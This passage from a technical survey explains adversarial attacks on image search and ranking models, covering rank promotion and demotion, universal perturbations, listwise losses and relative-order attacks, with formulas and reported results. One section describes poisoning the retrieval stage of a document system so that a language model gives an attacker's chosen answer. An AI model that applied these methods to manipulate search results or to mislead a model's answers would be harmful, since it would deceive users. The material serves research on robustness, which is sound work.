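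The formula resembles the triplet loss with the hinge, "max(0, …)", deliberately left out. Attackers often target a classifier by raising the loss it was trained on, but doing this with a triplet loss fails on the queries the model handles best. Suppose the margin is 0.1, the nearest positive is 0.3 away and the nearest negative is 0.9 away. The raw score is 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.5, so the hinge gives 0. It still gives 0 after any small change to the image, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

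The table compares this query with two others. The last column shows a hinge on the reversed inequality, which the attacker would lower instead of raise:

| Nearest positive | Nearest negative | Raw score *s* | max(0, *s*) | Reversed hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

An attacker who raises max(0, *s*) can make progress on the second query, where the positive leads by only 0.05, but not on the first. A random starting point helps only if it lifts *s* above zero, which is unlikely with a small budget. The model would then appear to resist attacks on its most confident results, although the attack had not properly tested them. Croce and Hein found that some classifiers similarly appeared robust because PGD had stalled.

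The reversed hinge is

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; m + \min_n \lVert f(x') - n\rVert - \min_p \lVert f(x') - p\rVert\Bigr)$$

and it is largest for the first query. While it is above zero, it equals 2*m* − *s*, so lowering it moves the pixels in exactly the same direction as raising the raw score. It becomes flat only when the negative leads by the full margin, as in the third row, and by then the attack has succeeded. The mis-ranking loss of Wang and colleagues is a hinge of this kind, so it also keeps its gradient on well-ranked queries.

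### Results on current encoders

Croce and colleagues measured how embedding shift affects encoders that many image search systems now use. They attacked 70 queries on each of two benchmarks of buildings, Oxford, with about 5,000 stored images, and Paris, with about 6,300. Each attack ran for 100 steps with a budget of 4 levels. DreamSim combines three encoders, which its developers tuned to match people's judgements of which images look alike. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2.

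| Encoder | Oxford mAP, clean | Oxford mAP, attacked | Paris mAP, clean | Paris mAP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 47.2 | 1.0 | 74.3 | 2.8 |
| CLIP (ConvNeXt-B) | 44.7 | 0.9 | 74.6 | 2.4 |
| DINO | 36.6 | 1.0 | 63.5 | 4.8 |
| DreamSim | 44.5 | 0.8 | 69.4 | 3.2 |

The risk that an embedding moves in a harmless direction therefore made little difference in these tests. Almost every true match dropped out of the upper part of the list, even though the attacker had no information about the database. This level of access is realistic because, as Croce and colleagues note, search systems often use encoders with public weights but keep their databases private.

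Kira and colleagues gave their attacker more information but a smaller budget. They attacked the released SuperVLAD and BoQ models, which both build on DINOv2, without the adversarial fine-tuning they propose as a defence. Before the attack, the models' R@1 ranged from 68.9% to 93.7% across the four place-recognition benchmarks. A budget of 1 level cut R@1 to at most 0.2%, and 2 levels or more cut it to 0.0%.

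Neither study ran both objectives on the same encoder, so the results don't show how much the attacker gains from knowing the database. The metrics also measure different kinds of damage. The low mAP figures mean that true matches moved down throughout the list, while an R@1 of zero means only that a wrong image came first, and the right street could still have been second.

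## How does an attacker promote or demote chosen items?

A seller who wants their own product to rank first, or a particular rival's product to rank too low to be seen, needs a specific change in the ranking rather than just any error. Zhou and colleagues designed attacks for this purpose, in which the attacker chooses which items to move and in which searches.

### From ranks to distances

Suppose a seller perturbs the photograph of their own product, a candidate *c*, to make it rank high for a set of queries *Q*. The seller wants the perturbation *r*, within the budget, that gives the smallest sum of ranks:

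$$\min_{\lVert r\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{q \in Q} \mathrm{rank}_q(c+r)$$

Because ranks change only in jumps, Zhou and colleagues restate the goal as a set of inequalities. The product comes first for a query *q* if *d*(*q*, *c* + *r*) < *d*(*q*, *x*) for every other candidate *x* in the database *X*. They replace each inequality with a hinge, which is zero if the inequality holds and otherwise equals the amount by which it fails, and add up the hinges:

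$$L = \sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{x \in X} \max\bigl(0,\; d(q,c+r) - d(q,x)\bigr)$$

Each term is a triplet loss with no margin and with the chosen item as the positive. PGD then lowers *L* within the budget.

For example, suppose there is one query, the other candidates lie at distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 from it, and the chosen item starts at 0.7:

| Distance of chosen item | Hinges against the other three | Loss | Rank |
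|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.55 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 0.25, 0.05, 0 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 0.19 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

Moving the item from 0.70 to 0.55 cuts the loss by almost half but leaves the rank at 4.

To demote an item, the attacker reverses each difference, so the loss reaches zero when the item is last. The attacker can also perturb the query instead, and then adds up the hinges over a set of chosen candidates. This gives four attacks:

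| Attack | Image perturbed | Goal | Example | Hinge for each other candidate *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA+ | candidate | promote | a seller's own product | max(0, *d*(*q*,*c*) − *d*(*q*,*x*)) |
| CA− | candidate | demote | a competitor's product | max(0, *d*(*q*,*x*) − *d*(*q*,*c*)) |
| QA+ | query | promote | an advertiser's products | max(0, *d*(*q*,*c*) − *d*(*q*,*x*)) |
| QA− | query | demote | products the advertiser wants to hide | max(0, *d*(*q*,*x*) − *d*(*q*,*c*)) |

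For a perturbed candidate and a single query, the sum of hinges is more complicated than necessary. Only *d*(*q*, *c*) changes, and the slope of the promotion loss with respect to it is the number of items still ahead of the candidate, which is 3 in the first row of the example. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this factor has no effect. Until the candidate ranks first, each step is the same as if the attacker were minimizing its distance to the query, and minimizing that distance requires no knowledge of the database. Demotion for a single query likewise amounts to the distance attack of Bai and colleagues.

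The hinges start to matter with several queries, because each query's influence on the item is proportional to the number of candidates still ahead of the item. A query for which the item ranks 10,001st has a thousand times as much influence as one for which it ranks 11th. The hinges also matter when the attacker perturbs the query, because that changes every distance.

### How far a candidate can move

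Zhou and colleagues measure success by normalised rank, which is the item's rank divided by the number of candidates, as a percentage:

$$R(q,c) = \frac{\mathrm{rank}_q(c)}{|X|} \times 100\%$$

A rank near 0% means the top of the list, and 100% means the bottom. Items and queries for promotion were chosen at random, so the average rank starts at 50%. For demotion, the chosen pairs were already close, since an attacker has little reason to demote an item that nobody sees.

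On Stanford Online Products, they attacked a ResNet-18 trained with the triplet loss, which had an R@1 of 63.1%. They perturbed each test image in turn with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 of 255 levels. The table gives the average normalised rank of the perturbed candidate:

| Goal | Before | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote | 50% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
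| Demote | 1.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

With one query, a barely visible change moves an arbitrary product from the middle of the list to the top, or from near the top to the bottom. But promotion for several queries is less effective than the percentages suggest. The test set has about 60,500 images, so 2.6% corresponds to an average rank of about 1,570, much further down than a shopper would scroll. Even 0.0% means only that the average rank was about 30 or better.

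The same budget achieved much less on simpler images. It promoted a candidate for one query only to 44.6% on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, and to 36.6% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. To reach 2.1% on MNIST, Zhou and colleagues needed a budget of 0.3, nearly a third of the full brightness range. That budget also demoted a candidate from 2.1% to 93.9%. These results fit Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that small changes add up over many pixels, since an MNIST image has 784 pixel values and the product photographs have 150,528. But the datasets also differ in difficulty, and Zhou and colleagues used different networks for them, so the number of pixels may not be the whole explanation.

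How the model was trained also seems to matter. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, an extended version of the first study, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked another ResNet-18 on the same product photographs. This model was about as accurate, with an R@1 of 62.9%, but demotion for one query reached only 55.7% with a budget of 2 levels and needed 8 levels to reach 99.3%. The slightly smaller budget may account for part of the gap, but the 99.7% in the first study does not hold for every model trained on this data.

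### Why several queries are harder

Zhou and colleagues suggest in the 2021 study that geometry is the main obstacle. One candidate cannot be close to two queries that are far apart. If the queries are a distance *D* apart, any point is at least *D*/2 from one of them. Suppose two queries have embeddings of length one at right angles. The best compromise lies halfway between them, 0.77 from each, and any other candidate closer than that to a query still ranks ahead of it for that query. With ten queries, all at right angles to each other, the best compromise is 1.17 from each. Optimisation is also harder, because PGD follows a single gradient that combines the queries' conflicting directions.

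Demotion is much less affected. The queries in those tests all came from images near the chosen candidate, so they tended to be near each other, and moving away from one usually meant moving away from the rest.

However, this limit applies to distances, and a ranking depends only on how those distances compare. An item far from every query can still come first if the correct results are even farther away. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) exploits this in systems that find images from a text description. The attack perturbs one image, with a budget of 16 levels, to bring its embedding close to the mean embedding of 100 captions. For embeddings of length one, this maximises the average cosine similarity to those captions. Unlike the hinges, this objective weights every query equally and doesn't require knowing the other images.

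They then added the perturbed image to a database of 5,000 photographs and searched it with 25,000 captions. With the ImageBind encoder, the perturbed image came first for about 21,000 captions, while the unperturbed image that came first most often did so for only 102. ImageBind places text and images in separate regions of its embedding space, so even a correct image has an average cosine similarity of only 0.311 to its caption. The perturbed image averaged 0.392, high enough to rank above most correct images.

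The attack was much weaker when the queries were also images, because image queries lie closer to the stored images. On photographs of birds, the perturbed image came first for 5.5% of queries with ImageBind and 4.1% with a version of CLIP. It reached the top ten for roughly 90% of queries, but that database held only 200 images.

### Promotion on newer retrievers

*One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025) tests promotion on newer models, in systems that retrieve screenshots of document pages for a language model to read before it answers a question. The attack adds one perturbed page to a database of 1,000, with a perturbation budget of 8 levels and full access to the models. Its retrieval loss raises the page's similarity to the target queries and lowers its similarity to all other queries.

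They compared CLIP with two retrievers built for documents. GME compares one embedding per page with one per query, as CLIP does. ColPali keeps many embeddings for each page and, for every word of the query, adds the similarity of the best match. The table gives the share of target queries for which the perturbed page came first, as a range over three language models:

| Retriever | One query | Five related queries | All queries |
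|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 80–88% | 90–98% |
| GME | 60–80% | 20–24% | 0% |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 12–20% | 0% |

For GME and ColPali, success falls as the number of queries grows, as expected from the geometry. CLIP is an exception, perhaps because an attack on all queries has no other queries to avoid. Shereen and colleagues explain the difference between the retrievers as Zhang and colleagues do. In two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, text and images form clearly separate groups for CLIP but not for the other two.

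These figures may understate how well promotion alone could work, because the same perturbation also had to make the language model give the attacker's chosen answer. Shereen and colleagues report that the optimiser could not balance the two goals for GME and ColPali. The one-query figures come from only five attempts with each pair of models.

For a single query, an attacker may be able to promote a page without a hidden perturbation. Shereen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, to generate a page for a target query. The page ranked first in every attempt with GME and CLIP and in 60% of attempts with ColPali. They attribute this to visible text in the generated pages. With five target queries, pages generated this way ranked first only 1% of the time.

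### Promoting an item through the query

When the attacker perturbs a candidate, the other items keep their order. A perturbed query can rearrange everything. In the lamp example, the query's embedding is (1, 0) and the list is A, B, C, D. Suppose the attacker wants D, which shows something else, to come first:

| Image perturbed | Rotation needed | New list |
|---|---|---|
| D | about 74° towards the query | D, A, B, C |
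| the query | about 63° towards D | D, B, A, C |

The second attack promotes D but also ranks B, which shows a different lamp, above A, the best match. The loss encourages such changes because it falls both when the query moves towards the chosen item and when it moves away from any item still ranked above the chosen one. At first, those items include the correct matches. Zhou and colleagues warn that a search for a lamp might then return shelves and toasters, and reveal the attack.

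They therefore add a second term to the loss. It takes the five items that ranked highest before the attack, leaving out the chosen ones, and applies the promotion loss to them:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{attack}} + \xi\, L_{\text{promote}}(\text{protected items})$$

The weight ξ sets how strongly the attack protects the original results. The two terms conflict when the goal is promotion, because the first penalizes ranking the chosen item behind the protected ones and the second penalizes ranking it ahead of them. For a chosen item and a protected item, both hinges are zero only if the two items are equally far from the query.

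Zhou and colleagues measured the trade-off on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 and one chosen item. The table gives average normalised ranks:

| Weight ξ | Promoted item (from 50%) | Protected items | Demoted item (from 0.5%) | Protected items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 33.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 55.5% | 35.6% |
| 100 | 14.1% | 0.6% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 37.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

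If the attack doesn't protect the original top five items, the chosen item rises to about 20th of 10,000, but those five fall to an average rank of about 3,360. With the largest weight on protecting them, they stay near the top and the chosen item barely moves.

Demotion is even harder to hide because the item to demote and the protected items all start among the query's nearest neighbours. In the first row, they all end up near the bottom, so the attack has mostly just moved the query away from its original neighbourhood. To demote one item and keep the rest in place, the attacker has to find a direction that separates it from very similar items.

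This worked better on Stanford Online Products. With a budget of 0.01, Zhou and colleagues promoted one item from 50% to 4.8% of the way down the list and kept the protected items at 0.2% on average. Demotion moved one item from 0.5% to 54.9% and left the protected items at 0.3%. In this database, 0.3% is about 180 places, an average that could mean one protected item fell 900 places or all five dropped off the first page. We therefore can't conclude from these averages that a shopper would notice no change. As with candidates, moving more items at once was harder, and ten promoted items reached an average of only 25.8%.

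The 2021 study replaced the fixed weight with one that grows exponentially as the protected items drop in the ranking. On photographs of cars, demotion of one item then reached 10.0% with a budget of 2 levels but only 3.8% with 8 levels. Zhou and colleagues explain that larger changes displace the protected items early, so the penalty dominates and the optimisation shifts to restoring their positions. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the weaker result reflects a failure of the optimiser, not a more robust model. Without the protective term, the attack with 8 levels reached 99.6%.

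For current encoders, the closest test of demotion through the query is the place-recognition attack of Kira and colleagues. They modelled it on these objectives but did not try to demote one chosen item or to preserve the ranks of the others. Whether an attacker could do both on a DINOv2-based model is still untested.

### One perturbation for many images

So far, the attacker has computed a new perturbation for every image. A seller with thousands of photographs might prefer a single pattern to add to all of them. Zhou and colleagues looked for one by adding up the attack loss over 5% of the MNIST test images and optimising a single *r* for the whole sum. They then added it to another 5% that they had not used. For one query or one chosen item, with no protected items, the average normalised ranks were:

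| Attack | Separate perturbations | Shared perturbation | Shared, on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote, candidate perturbed | 50% → 2.1% | 50% → 18.1% | 50% → 18.5% |
| Demote, candidate perturbed | 2.1% → 93.9% | 0.6% → 9.5% | 0.7% → 9.4% |
| Promote, query perturbed | 50% → 0.2% | 50% → 20.5% | 50% → 21.0% |
| Demote, query perturbed | 0.5% → 94.1% | 2.1% → 7.6% | 2.2% → 7.4% |

The shared pattern works almost as well on new images as on those used to compute it, possibly because MNIST images of the same digit look much alike, as Zhou and colleagues note. The pattern is weaker than separate perturbations, and the table does not support their description of this loss as slight, especially for demotion.

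Perturbations were also much weaker on other networks. Zhou and colleagues exchanged perturbed MNIST images among three small networks. Candidates promoted on one network reached 24% to 35% on another, compared with 2% to 17% on the network used to compute them. Demoted candidates reached only 9% to 12%, compared with 64% to 94%. Perturbed queries, which also had to preserve the original results, transferred worst. The items they were meant to promote stayed between 40% and 46%.

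## How can a whole list be attacked when it is too long to compute with?

The shared pattern of Zhou and colleagues was meant only to move chosen items. Li and colleagues had earlier looked for a single pattern that would ruin the search for any query image. Researchers already knew of such universal perturbations for classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) attributes them to correlations between different parts of a classifier's decision boundary, which let one pattern push many images across it.

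An attacker targeting a search system wants true matches to drop throughout the list, for every query. The obvious objective would compare every pair of candidates, but there are far too many pairs to compute.

### From candidates to landmarks

An ordinal relation records which of two distances is larger, but not by how much, such as "the query is closer to A than to B". A ranked list is a set of these relations, one for each pair of items. Li and colleagues used 6,403 photographs to represent their data, and a list of that length contains about 20 million pairs. They trained their perturbation on 1,691 query images, which would bring the total to about 35 billion.

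They replace the candidates with a few representatives. They group the 6,403 embeddings by K-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. The final centres are the landmarks. With 100 landmarks, for example, a query would have 4,950 pairs to compare. *Ordinal Constrained Binary Code Learning for Nearest Neighbor Search* (2016) had used a similar shortcut to compress images into short binary codes, preserving the order only through a small set such as clusters or random samples.

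A landmark in this attack is a point in embedding space, which need not match any building or even any single photograph. The term can be confusing because the Oxford test photographs show 11 landmarks in the ordinary sense, such as famous buildings.

The idea comes from the theory of ordinal embedding, which studies whether the positions of points can be recovered from ordinal relations alone, like drawing a map from statements such as "York is closer to Leeds than to London". *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) proves that as the points fill a connected region ever more densely, the map converges to the correct one, except for its position, orientation and scale.

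Arias-Castro shows that knowing the order of each point's distances to a set of landmarks can replace comparing everything with everything, as long as the landmarks also come to fill the region. With *n* points and ℓ landmarks, this takes on the order of *n*ℓ² + ℓ³ comparisons. Since ℓ can grow as slowly as one likes, the total can grow only slightly faster than *n*.

The attack uses this theory to reduce computation, but the theory's guarantee does not apply to it. The proof assumes a small, fixed number of dimensions, while image embeddings have hundreds or thousands. No practical number of cluster centres could come close to every point in such a space, so a landmark represents its cluster only roughly. Suppose an attack moves the query to a distance of 0.6 from one landmark and 1.0 from another. If every candidate lies within 0.15 of its landmark, all of the first cluster ranks ahead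 of all of the second. If some lie 0.3 away, the two clusters can mix in the list.

### The pairwise attack: swapping the nearest and farthest clusters

The simpler of the two ranking attacks in the study uses only two clusters per image, the one the image belongs to and the one farthest from it. Let *f*′ be the embedding of an image after adding the universal perturbation δ, *f*ₖ the embedding of a clean image from the same cluster, and *f*ⱼ one from the farthest cluster. The attacker lowers

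$$L(\delta) = \sum \max\bigl(0,\; \alpha + d(f', f_j) - d(f', f_k)\bigr)$$

where the sum runs over all such triples and α is a margin. If the two distances are 1.2 and 0.4 and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.9. It reaches zero once the image from the farthest cluster is closer than the image from the same cluster by 0.1.

This is a triplet loss with the roles reversed, like the mis-ranking loss of Wang and colleagues, but it uses clusters instead of labels. It ignores every cluster between the nearest and the farthest. With three clusters, the loss can be zero for three different orders: farthest, middle, nearest; farthest, nearest, middle; or middle, farthest, nearest. Li and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of the pairwise attack and therefore propose another that accounts for the whole order.

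### The listwise attack: scoring a reversed list

Average precision cannot express a preference about the middle cluster. As *Integrating Listwise Ranking into Pairwise-based Image-Text Retrieval* (2023) points out, it recognises only matches and non-matches. The listwise attack uses normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, which allows each item its own grade. If *y*ᵢ is the grade of the item in place *i*, then

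$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{2^{y_i} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\text{largest possible DCG}}$$

The numerator is the item's gain, and the denominator discounts it by position. An item keeps all of its gain in first place, 63% in second and 50% in third. A list in the ideal order scores 1.

Search engineers give high grades to relevant items and try to raise the ranking score. Li and colleagues reverse the order of the landmarks for the clean query, so that the farthest landmark gets the highest grade. The attacker also tries to raise the score, which is now perfect when the list is completely reversed. To keep the list short, the attack samples a few images from each cluster at a time.

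Take three landmarks with grades of 2, 1 and 0 for the farthest, middle and nearest, which give gains of 3, 1 and 0. The clean order has a DCG of 0 + 1/1.585 + 3/2 = 2.131. The reversed order has 3 + 1/1.585 + 0 = 3.631, so the clean list scores 2.131/3.631 = 0.587. The attacker could swap any two landmarks:

| Places swapped | New order | NDCG | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | nearest, middle, farthest | 0.587 | |
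| first and third | farthest, middle, nearest | 1.000 | 0.413 |
| first and second | middle, nearest, farthest | 0.689 | 0.102 |
| second and third | nearest, farthest, middle | 0.659 | 0.072 |

Exchanging the nearest and farthest landmarks counts four times as much as any other swap, so the attack mainly targets that swap. Of the two smaller swaps, it gives more weight to the one at the top of the list, because the steep drop in the discount between first and second place outweighs the larger difference in gains between the lower pair.

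### A substitute for the missing gradient

Like a rank, NDCG has no useful gradient. Burges, Ragno and Le faced this problem when training web search engines, as they describe in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*. Their method, LambdaRank, sorts the items and then directly specifies how hard to push each one up or down. These pushes are called lambdas. Each pair of items contributes equal and opposite pushes to its two members, in proportion to how much NDCG would change if they swapped places.

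For the attack, let *u* be the item of a pair with the higher target grade and *v* the other, and let *d*ᵤ and *d*ᵥ be their distances from the perturbed query. With positive lambdas, the substitute gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NDCG}}{\partial \delta} \approx \sum_{(u,v)} \lambda_{uv}\left(\frac{\partial d_v}{\partial \delta} - \frac{\partial d_u}{\partial \delta}\right), \qquad \lambda_{uv} = \frac{|\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{uv}|}{1 + e^{\,d_v - d_u}}$$

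A step along this gradient moves the query away from *v* and towards *u*. The weight is larger while *u* is still farther away than *v*, and shrinks once the pair is in the order the attacker wants. Embeddings of length one are at most 2 apart, so the factor 1/(1 + *e*^(*d*ᵥ − *d*ᵤ)) stays between 0.12 and 0.88, and the change in NDCG largely determines how much each pair counts towards the gradient.

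The formula in the paper instead subtracts the derivative of *d*(*f*, *f*ⱼ) from itself, which would make every term zero. The second *j* should be a *k*, and the published conference version has the same error. Li and colleagues also put a minus sign in front of the lambda, as Burges (2010) does in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*. In Burges's text, the minus sign comes from a cost that training lowers, but by that point the text has switched to a utility that training raises. Since the attack adds the sign of its gradient to the perturbation, a reader who copies the printed signs could push the list the wrong way. The reader can check the signs by seeing whether a step brings the items with high target grades closer.

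LambdaRank is also a rule of thumb. Burges and colleagues chose its forces by trying ten sets on web search data and keeping the one that worked best. Burges later reported evidence that training this way does bring a search model's weights to a maximum of NDCG, but that evidence doesn't cover attacks that change an image's pixels.

In the example, suppose the nearest, middle and farthest landmarks are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 from the query. Adding up the forces gives:

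| Landmark | Listwise attack | Pairwise attack |
|---|---|---|
| nearest | pushed away, 0.35 | pushed away, 1 |
| middle | pulled closer, 0.02 | no force |
| farthest | pulled closer, 0.33 | pulled closer, 1 |

Only the relative sizes within each column matter. On the middle landmark, the pull from one pair nearly cancels the push from the other, so the listwise attack starts in almost the same direction as the pairwise one. Adding landmarks doesn't spread the effort evenly. If the grade rises by one with each landmark, the farthest landmark gets about half of the total gain, however long the list is, because the gain grows exponentially with the grade.

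### Training one perturbation for every image

The attack starts from a blank perturbation and goes through the training images one by one, taking one PGD step with momentum for each. Once many pixels reach the budget ε, clipping cancels further steps, so the attack halves the whole perturbation and continues. The paper's main text does not give the value of ε, the margin or the number of clusters, which makes the results hard to compare with those of other attacks.

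Image size is a complication that most classifiers avoid, because they shrink or crop every input to a fixed size. Retrieval models accept images of different sizes, and resizing can destroy a perturbation. Li and colleagues therefore resize each training image at random, keeping its proportions roughly the same, and stretch the perturbation to fit. They tested how much this helps on two of their models:

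| Image sizes during training (pixels) | AlexNet, drop in scores | VGG-16, drop in scores |
|---|---|---|
| always 362 | 16.89% | 25.87% |
| always 1,024 | 24.69% | 30.42% |
| 128 to 1,024 | 53.21% | 61.93% |
| 256 to 1,024 | 56.88% | 63.72% |
| 512 to 1,024 | 51.41% | 55.02% |
| 768 to 1,024 | 39.21% | 42.08% |

Varying the size over a wide enough range at least doubled the damage compared with either fixed size. Extending the range down to 128 pixels made the attack slightly weaker.

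The figures in the table are mean dropping rates. For a universal perturbation on a classifier, researchers usually report the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes. A ranking has no label to change, so Li and colleagues define the dropping rate as the share of a retrieval score *M* that the attack removes:

$$\mathrm{DR} = \frac{M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{attacked})}{M(\text{clean})} \times 100\%$$

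The dropping rate is the proportion by which an attack lowers a score. If mAP falls from 80 to 20, the rate is 75%. A fall from 10 to 5 counts as much as one from 80 to 40, because both are 50%. The mean dropping rate averages this over fourteen scores on the Oxford and Paris photographs, of which eight are mAP values and six are precision among the first ten results. The scores cover the original datasets for both cities and revised versions with easy, medium and hard settings.

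### Results on six models

The six models combine three networks with two ways of pooling features into an embedding. MAC keeps the largest value in each feature channel, while GeM takes a generalised mean. For each model, Li and colleagues trained one perturbation with each of three losses and added it to the query images. The table gives mean dropping rates:

| Model | Label attack | Pairwise attack | Listwise attack |
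|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MAC | 15.47% | 44.35% | 48.33% |
| AlexNet, GeM | 43.51% | 54.12% | 56.88% |
| VGG-16, MAC | 61.80% | 66.94% | 67.96% |
| VGG-16, GeM | 57.60% | 62.64% | 63.72% |
| ResNet-101, MAC | 31.27% | 59.71% | 62.60% |
| ResNet-101, GeM | 23.76% | 66.69% | 68.47% |

For the last model, on the easy Oxford setting, about 8.3 of the first ten results were correct before the attack. This fell to 6.6 under the label attack, 2.9 under the pairwise attack and 2.7 under the listwise attack. These attacks are weaker than ones that compute a new perturbation for each query, as expected, because their pattern has to work on photographs it was not trained on.

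Replacing the label loss with the pairwise loss added 20 percentage points on average, and replacing the pairwise loss with the listwise one added about 2. The listwise attack had the higher mean on all six models, which suggests a real but small advantage, though on VGG-16 with MAC pooling the pairwise attack did more damage on all seven Paris scores.

The study reports one figure per attack, with no measure of how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. There is a hint that the variation could be larger than the listwise advantage. When Li and colleagues took the listwise perturbation for ResNet-101 with GeM pooling and used it against the MAC version, the dropping rate was 67.91%. The perturbation trained on the MAC version itself reached only 62.60%. A stronger perturbation for that model therefore existed, and the attack had missed it by more than 5 points, while the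 listwise loss never gained more than 4 points over the pairwise one. (Between different networks, the perturbations transferred poorly, with dropping rates of 8% to 24%, and the study also tries to copy a hidden model instead.)

Li and colleagues attribute the listwise attack's advantage to the extra ranking information. They also observe that the two attacks return similar wrong images, often sculptures or oil paintings, because the listwise objective contains the pairwise one. The forces in the three-landmark example are consistent with this. If an attacker only wants searches to fail, most of the benefit comes from pushing the query towards the farthest cluster, and random resizing matters far more than the order of the clusters in between.

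### Is the label attack a fair comparison?

The photographs have no class labels that suit all three attacks, so Li and colleagues used each image's cluster number as a pseudo-label. They trained a classifier to predict these pseudo-labels, then attacked the classifier with a loss like the one Carlini and Wagner popularised. This loss compares the score of the clean image's label with the highest score among the other labels.

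In some ways, this helps the label attack. The pseudo-labels come from the victim model's own embeddings, so they contain information about that model that ordinary labels lack. Each image also belongs to the cluster whose centre is nearest, so an attack that changes the cluster also changes which landmark comes first. The label attacks in earlier sections were not linked to the list in this way.

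But the two losses require different amounts of change. The label loss reaches zero as soon as any other cluster scores higher than the image's own, and the easiest one to reach is often a close neighbour. The pairwise loss stays above zero until the farthest cluster is closer than the image's own by a margin. In the three-landmark example, moving the middle landmark to first place is enough for the label attack, but it produces only a quarter of the possible increase in NDCG.

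The comparison therefore changes both whether the loss uses labels or distances and how far the image has to move. A label attack that aimed for the farthest cluster's label, with a margin, would separate the two effects. Without that test, the 43-point gap on ResNet-101 with GeM pooling cannot be attributed to distances alone. The network also matters, since the same label loss came within about 5 points of the pairwise loss on both VGG-16 models.

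In *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2019) used a more demanding label baseline, which pushes each image towards its least likely class. They trained universal perturbations with a budget of 10 levels against five networks that search for pedestrians. On DukeMTMC-reID, the label attack removed 77% to 89% of mAP, and their listwise attack removed 97% to 99%. The listwise attack thus kept an advantage of 10 to 20 points when the label attack also aimed far away, although the models and photographs were different. Their breakdown by loss doesn't include a pairwise attack, so it doesn't show how much the list itself contributes.

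### Other ways to make a list differentiable

Ding and colleagues keep the list short without using landmarks. They take 32 training images at a time and treat each one as a query, with the other 31 as its candidates. They also attack average precision directly by replacing the sorted list with a histogram of distances.

The attack divides each item between the two nearest bins of a distance histogram. In an ordinary histogram, an item stays in one bin until it jumps to the next, which is the same problem that ranks have. With bins centred at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, a candidate at distance 0.6 counts as 0.8 of an item in the second bin and 0.2 in the third. At distance 0.7, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. Precision at each bin is the share of positives among all items in that bin and closer bins, and it changes smoothly as the query moves. Averaging these precisions over the positives gives an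 approximate average precision, which the attacker lowers by gradient steps.

This attack cut mAP on DukeMTMC-reID from 75.90 to 1.15 on ResNet-50, the model that the attacker could see, and the listwise loss helped most there. The perturbation was closely fitted to that model, and on a different network, SENet154, it removed only 21.89% of mAP, less than the 30.53% that the label attack removed. A penalty on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels mattered more for attacking other models. Adding it raised the reduction on SENet154 to 71.28% but lowered the reduction on ResNet-50 from 98.49% to 92.14%.

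A third approach replaces each rank with a smooth approximation, so that the attacker can compute a gradient. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) use it in *Beyond Score Changes* to attack models that score photographs for visual quality. These models take no query, but their scores rank a set of photographs, and the attacker wants to reverse that ranking. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for two identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Some defences also use smooth approximations of ranks.

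Perturbing all the photographs together would require too much memory, so the attack works in two stages. It first optimises only the scores, one per photograph, to find target scores that reverse the order. It then perturbs each photograph separately to bring its score close to its target.

Small errors in the second stage can undo the first. Yang and colleagues give the example of three photographs with scores of 3, 2 and 1 and targets of 4.99, 5.00 and 5.01. If the perturbed photographs score 5.00, 4.99 and 4.98, every score is within 0.03 of its target, but the order has not changed and the correlation is 1 instead of −1. They therefore add a term that spreads the targets out. With targets of 0, 3.99 and 5.01, the photographs keep the target order as long as the error in each score is below 0.51. The full attack made the correlation negative on all four models they tested.

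This division of labour relies on each photograph having its own score, which the attacker can change without affecting the others. It could also work for a search in which the attacker controls many candidates and knows the query. An attacker who perturbs the query can't move candidates independently, because any change to the query image alters every distance in the list, so some target orders may be impossible to achieve.

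## Can an attacker dictate the exact order?

Suppose a shop's image search lists product A, the bestseller, just ahead of its rivals B and C. An attacker working for the rivals wants shoppers to see C first, then B, then A. Sending A to the bottom would be excessive and look odd in a search with A's own photograph. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes this scenario and an attack that fits it. The attacker posts perturbed photographs of A on a promotional website, and shoppers use them as queries.

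### From an order to a loss

The attacker picks *k* candidates, usually from the top of the list, and the order they should appear in. Call them *c*₁ to *c*ₖ in that order, and call the perturbed query *q′*. The attack succeeds if

$$d(q',c_1) < d(q',c_2) < \dots < d(q',c_k)$$

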